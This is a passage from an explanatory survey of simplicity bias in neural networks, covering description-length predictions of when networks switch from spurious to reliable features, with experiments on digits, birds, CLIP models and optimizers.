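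Each picture had four blocks: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. In training, all four blocks predicted the label. In each of four test sets, only one block still did, and guessing gave 50% accuracy.

| Block that still predicts the label | Network trained on that block alone | Best of 32 ordinary networks | Best of 96 varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 99.7% | 95.8% |
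| House number | 89.7% | 50.0% | 84.7% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% | 71.7% |
| Photograph | 68.7% | 50.1% | 61.7% |

The ordinary networks differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them used the digit. The varied collection included networks that used each of the other blocks, but someone still has to choose the right one. The last column shows the result of the best network on each shifted test set. The training data alone could not have identified that network, so the missing-data objection applies here too.

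The gains were smaller on more realistic images. On photographs of activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice when the training pictures showed climbing on rock, the best network's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. On pictures in a style missing from the training data, such as sketches, its average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

### When a complex rule becomes worthwhile

These experiments don't explain when a network will give up a simple feature for a better one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive a prediction by assuming that a learner picks the rule that gives the shortest two-part message for the training labels, as in Goldblum and colleagues' method. For N cases the total length is

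L(rule) + N × (average log loss of the rule),

where L(rule) is the rule's description length. The first term is a fixed cost, and the second grows with the data. A complex rule with a lower loss therefore becomes the better choice once

N > (difference in description length) / (difference in loss per case).

Suppose the task is to tell water birds from land birds. A rule based on the background costs 50 bits and errs on 2% of cases, while a rule based on the bird's shape costs 2,000 bits and never errs. Recording which cases the background rule gets wrong takes

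−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits per case.

The shape rule costs 1,950 bits more, so it wins only above about 1,950/0.1414, or 13,800 examples.

| Training examples | Total with the background rule | Total with the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 191 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,464 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 13,800 | 2,002 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 50,000 | 7,122 bits | 2,000 bits |

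A learner with 10,000 photographs would choose the background rule and do badly if the birds later appeared against other backgrounds. Either more photographs of the same kind or more varied ones would solve the problem. If the background rule erred on 10% of the training cases, encoding its errors would take an average of 0.47 bits per case, and the learner would choose the shape rule once it had more than about 4,200 examples. But if the background rule never erred, no amount of data would lead the learner to choose the shape rule. This was true of Shah and colleagues' first datasets, in which the simple feature was always right.

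### How closely networks matched the prediction

To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues used *prequential coding* to measure the description lengths of rules that a network learns. In this method, the network trains on the cases seen so far, encodes the labels of the next batch, and then trains again with that batch included. The early batches take more bits than the later ones because the network hasn't yet learned the rule. These extra bits add up to the rule's description length, so a rule counts as simple if the network can learn it from few cases. They measured one feature at a time by shuffling all the others.

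Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In the first scenario, the digit was always a reliable guide to the label, and its colour matched the label in 75% of cases. They trained a new network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on each of many training set sizes, and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled the colours or the digits. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit when they had more. They switched at about the predicted training set size, but gradually, because a real network can use a little of both features. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched with less data, as predicted.

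Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in value. This strongly supports the trade-off in small networks. It doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape, because the description lengths come from how fast the same kind of network learns.

A training set large enough to teach a complex feature can still be too small to make that feature worth using. This could explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a noisy linear feature although better features were available, a result that may look like a counterexample. The information missing from the noisy feature amounted to only about 0.1 bits per case. If a network needs n cases to learn a 7-slab feature by itself, that feature's description length could be as high as about n bits, because encoding a yes-or-no label takes one bit when the network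 can only guess it. At a saving of 0.1 bits per case, the network might not switch to the 7-slab feature until about 10n cases.

### When more data hurt

In Marty and colleagues' second scenario, the digit matched the label in only 85% of cases. Each picture also had a watermark along one edge, drawn from 50 patterns in one environment and 50 different ones in another. Green meant "below 5" in the first environment and "5 or more" in the second, and red meant the opposite. Colour alone therefore didn't predict the label, but a network that had memorised which watermarks belonged to which environment could use colour to predict every label, including the 15% that didn't match the digit. That rule fails in an environment with new watermarks.

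The networks relied on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. Their accuracy then fell on test pictures where only the digit still predicted the label. The switch took more data when there were more watermark patterns, and less when the digit was less reliable.

An extension of the bird example shows both effects. Suppose the shape rule errs on 1% of cases because some photographers mislabel their pictures, and a third rule, 10,000 bits long, predicts those mistakes by recognising each photographer's camera. The shape rule now gives the shortest total description only between about 32,000 and 99,000 examples. With fewer examples the learner uses the background, and with more it uses the camera rule, which will fail with new cameras.

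Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of data can therefore help after a shift. This would be difficult in practice because someone would have to know where the useful range ends. Collecting data from more environments seems safer, because it exposes the errors of simple spurious rules and makes the peculiarities of each environment harder to memorise.

### Features learned midway through training

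Training length may also matter when the amount of data stays the same. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) studied networks that start with very small weights. They proved that early in training the important units line up in a few directions, however many units the network has. They also showed that the bias becomes stronger late in training for one family of datasets that no straight line can separate. This second result relies on an assumption that they checked by experiment.

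They tested the idea on pictures that paired a digit with a photograph from one of ten categories. In training, each digit always came with the same category. After the shift, the pairing was random, and the photograph determined the correct label. At various points in training, they fitted a new linear classifier to the values in the network's last hidden layer, using correctly labelled pictures from after the shift.

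The new classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, whereas a network trained on the photographs alone reached about 90%. When the classifier had a penalty on large coefficients, its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data. Without the penalty, accuracy held up, but the coefficients were about 50 times larger. So the network still contained the information about the photographs, but the digit features had grown so much that this information was hard to use.

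This is evidence that stopping training early can make a network easier to adapt. It doesn't show that the original network would predict better after the shift, because the new classifier learned from shifted examples. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy on familiar data, as Tsoy and Konstantinov point out.

### Image models that gained from a stronger bias

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* found several cases where a stronger simplicity bias helped after a shift, although the results so far suggest it should do harm. The researchers took CLIP models, which had already learned to match a large collection of images with their captions, then trained them further on particular tasks and varied the strength of the bias. They did this by replacing ReLU with smoother functions in ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and by rescaling the layer normalization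 in a vision transformer. They measured the bias by comparing a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image with its sensitivity to fine detail.

The clearest gains came on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With a stronger simplicity bias, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.7% on familiar data. On two newly collected sets of photographs of the same categories, it rose from 90.2% to 92.3% and from 86.0% to 87.2%. The larger ResNet-101 also improved on all three.

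The results were less consistent on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the shifted photographs come from cameras at other locations. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over species, and they account for both missed animals and false identifications.

| Model and bias | Familiar locations | New locations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unchanged | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.9 |
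| ResNet-50, stronger | 46.2 | 27.0 | 36.6 |
| ResNet-101, unchanged | 44.4 | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| ResNet-101, stronger | 48.0 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
| Vision transformer, unchanged | 45.8 | 24.7 | 35.3 |
| Vision transformer, weaker | 46.9 | 26.6 | 36.7 |
| Vision transformer, stronger | 44.3 | 26.6 | 35.5 |

Relative to the unchanged models, the average score rose by 4.8% for ResNet-50 and 9.9% for ResNet-101. At these settings, only ResNet-101 improved at both familiar and new locations. ResNet-50 did slightly worse at new locations, although an even stronger bias gave it small gains at both. The vision transformer scored best on average with a weaker bias, and changing its bias in either direction raised its score at new locations by nearly two points. Some of these differences may therefore have little to do with simplicity.

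The stronger bias also made most deliberate attacks more effective. Strengthening the bias lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 41% to 27% under one standard attack, which changes pixels slightly to cause errors. Shah and colleagues had expected this kind of weakness in a network that relies on one simple feature, because an attacker needs to disturb only that feature.

### Why the findings differ

"Simplicity" means something different in each of these experiments. Shah and colleagues counted the pieces in a decision boundary, Marty and colleagues measured how quickly a network learns, and the CLIP experiments measured sensitivity to coarse patterns. A blue sky and the outline of a large bird are both coarse patterns, so a model that ignores fine detail could rely on either. The CLIP results therefore don't show whether the stronger bias made the models depend more on backgrounds.

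An experiment with optimizers, the methods that adjust a network's weights, shows how much the measure matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a faster optimizer that has become popular for training language models. In simplified networks, SGD learns the strongest feature first and then the others one by one, while a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same rate. The experiment used pictures of handwritten digits with a single bright pixel added, whose position indicated the correct digit.

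When the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. A rule listing ten pixel positions is surely shorter than a rule for reading handwriting, so program length would give the wrong prediction for SGD. The pixel's brightness mattered more than program length. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. When it was very bright, Muon did better on those digits because SGD then relied mostly on the pixel.

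*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a formula for a linear model with one lasting feature and one spurious feature. The spurious feature dominates if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and lasting features, and α is the share of training cases in which the spurious feature matches the label. The two sides are proportional to how fast the model's weights on the two features grow at the start of training. A spurious feature that matches 95% of the labels needs to be about 11% stronger than the lasting one, and a feature that matches 75% needs to be twice as strong. Strength in this sense is a property of how the data represent a feature, and someone can change it by rescaling the inputs.

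Pretraining is another difference. The networks in the pessimistic experiments mostly started from random weights, while the CLIP models had already learned a lot about images. Marty and colleagues expect such training to lower the description length of complex rules, so that a model can adopt them with less data. In the bird example, if pretraining shortened the shape rule from 2,000 bits to 200, the model would switch to it at about 1,100 examples instead of 13,800. This could explain why a stronger bias did less harm in the CLIP models, but the CLIP experiments didn't include the same models without pretraining.

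The most important difference is probably whether the simple feature still predicts the label after the shift. Shah and colleagues deliberately made sure it didn't. The new CIFAR-10 photographs show the same kinds of objects and don't reverse any feature, so a model that ignores unreliable fine detail may benefit. Dragutinović and colleagues provide a clear example of a shift after which a simple rule still works. Their network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats, but it saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. When trained with SGD, it learned one shared rule and gave correct answers for the other 35. When trained with the simplified form of Muon, it memorised the combinations it had seen and did poorly on the rest.

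### Which predictions the evidence favours

The empirical account predicted that a network would follow the simplest rule that fits, even if that rule fails after the shift. The experiments with constructed features support this if "simple" means easy for that network to learn. The translation experiment also fits Ge and colleagues' assumption that the simplest rule is the one that still holds after the shift, although it doesn't test their rates. The prediction has limited use, because someone has to measure learning speed for each feature, network and optimizer before applying it.

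The four-block pictures also show a problem with using PAC-Bayes bounds after a shift. The ordinary networks all relied on the digit, so they still agreed when the digit became useless, and they were wrong together about half the time. Germain and colleagues' first bound includes a term for shared errors, which they assume is low in practice. That assumption would have been badly wrong here. The distance D in Ben-David and colleagues' bound would have reflected the change, because a rule based on the digit and one based on the photograph agree throughout training but disagree on half the later cases.

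None of these experiments tests the prediction from Solomonoff induction about how quickly a learner recovers after the data change. They also don't address the Bayesian question of how often changes happen outside the laboratory.

For large pretrained models, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a language model's loss can fall as soon as the model recognises a familiar phrase or template, before it has learned anything that requires reasoning. It proposes finding the examples that a model learns early, then repeating or rephrasing the harder ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) says that simplicity bias has no known general solution and proposes removing the dominant directions from each weight update. It adds that developers of language models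 currently rely on collecting enough varied data to cover every combination of features. Marty and colleagues' theory suggests that this approach can work only if the data include cases where the spurious feature fails.

The theory's predicted switching points remain untested on large models. Marty and colleagues had to train a network from scratch for every point on their curves, so they kept to small networks and digits. Testing a large model would require a less compute-intensive way to measure how many bits a rule takes to encode after pretraining, and a distribution shift that distinguishes that rule from simpler ones.
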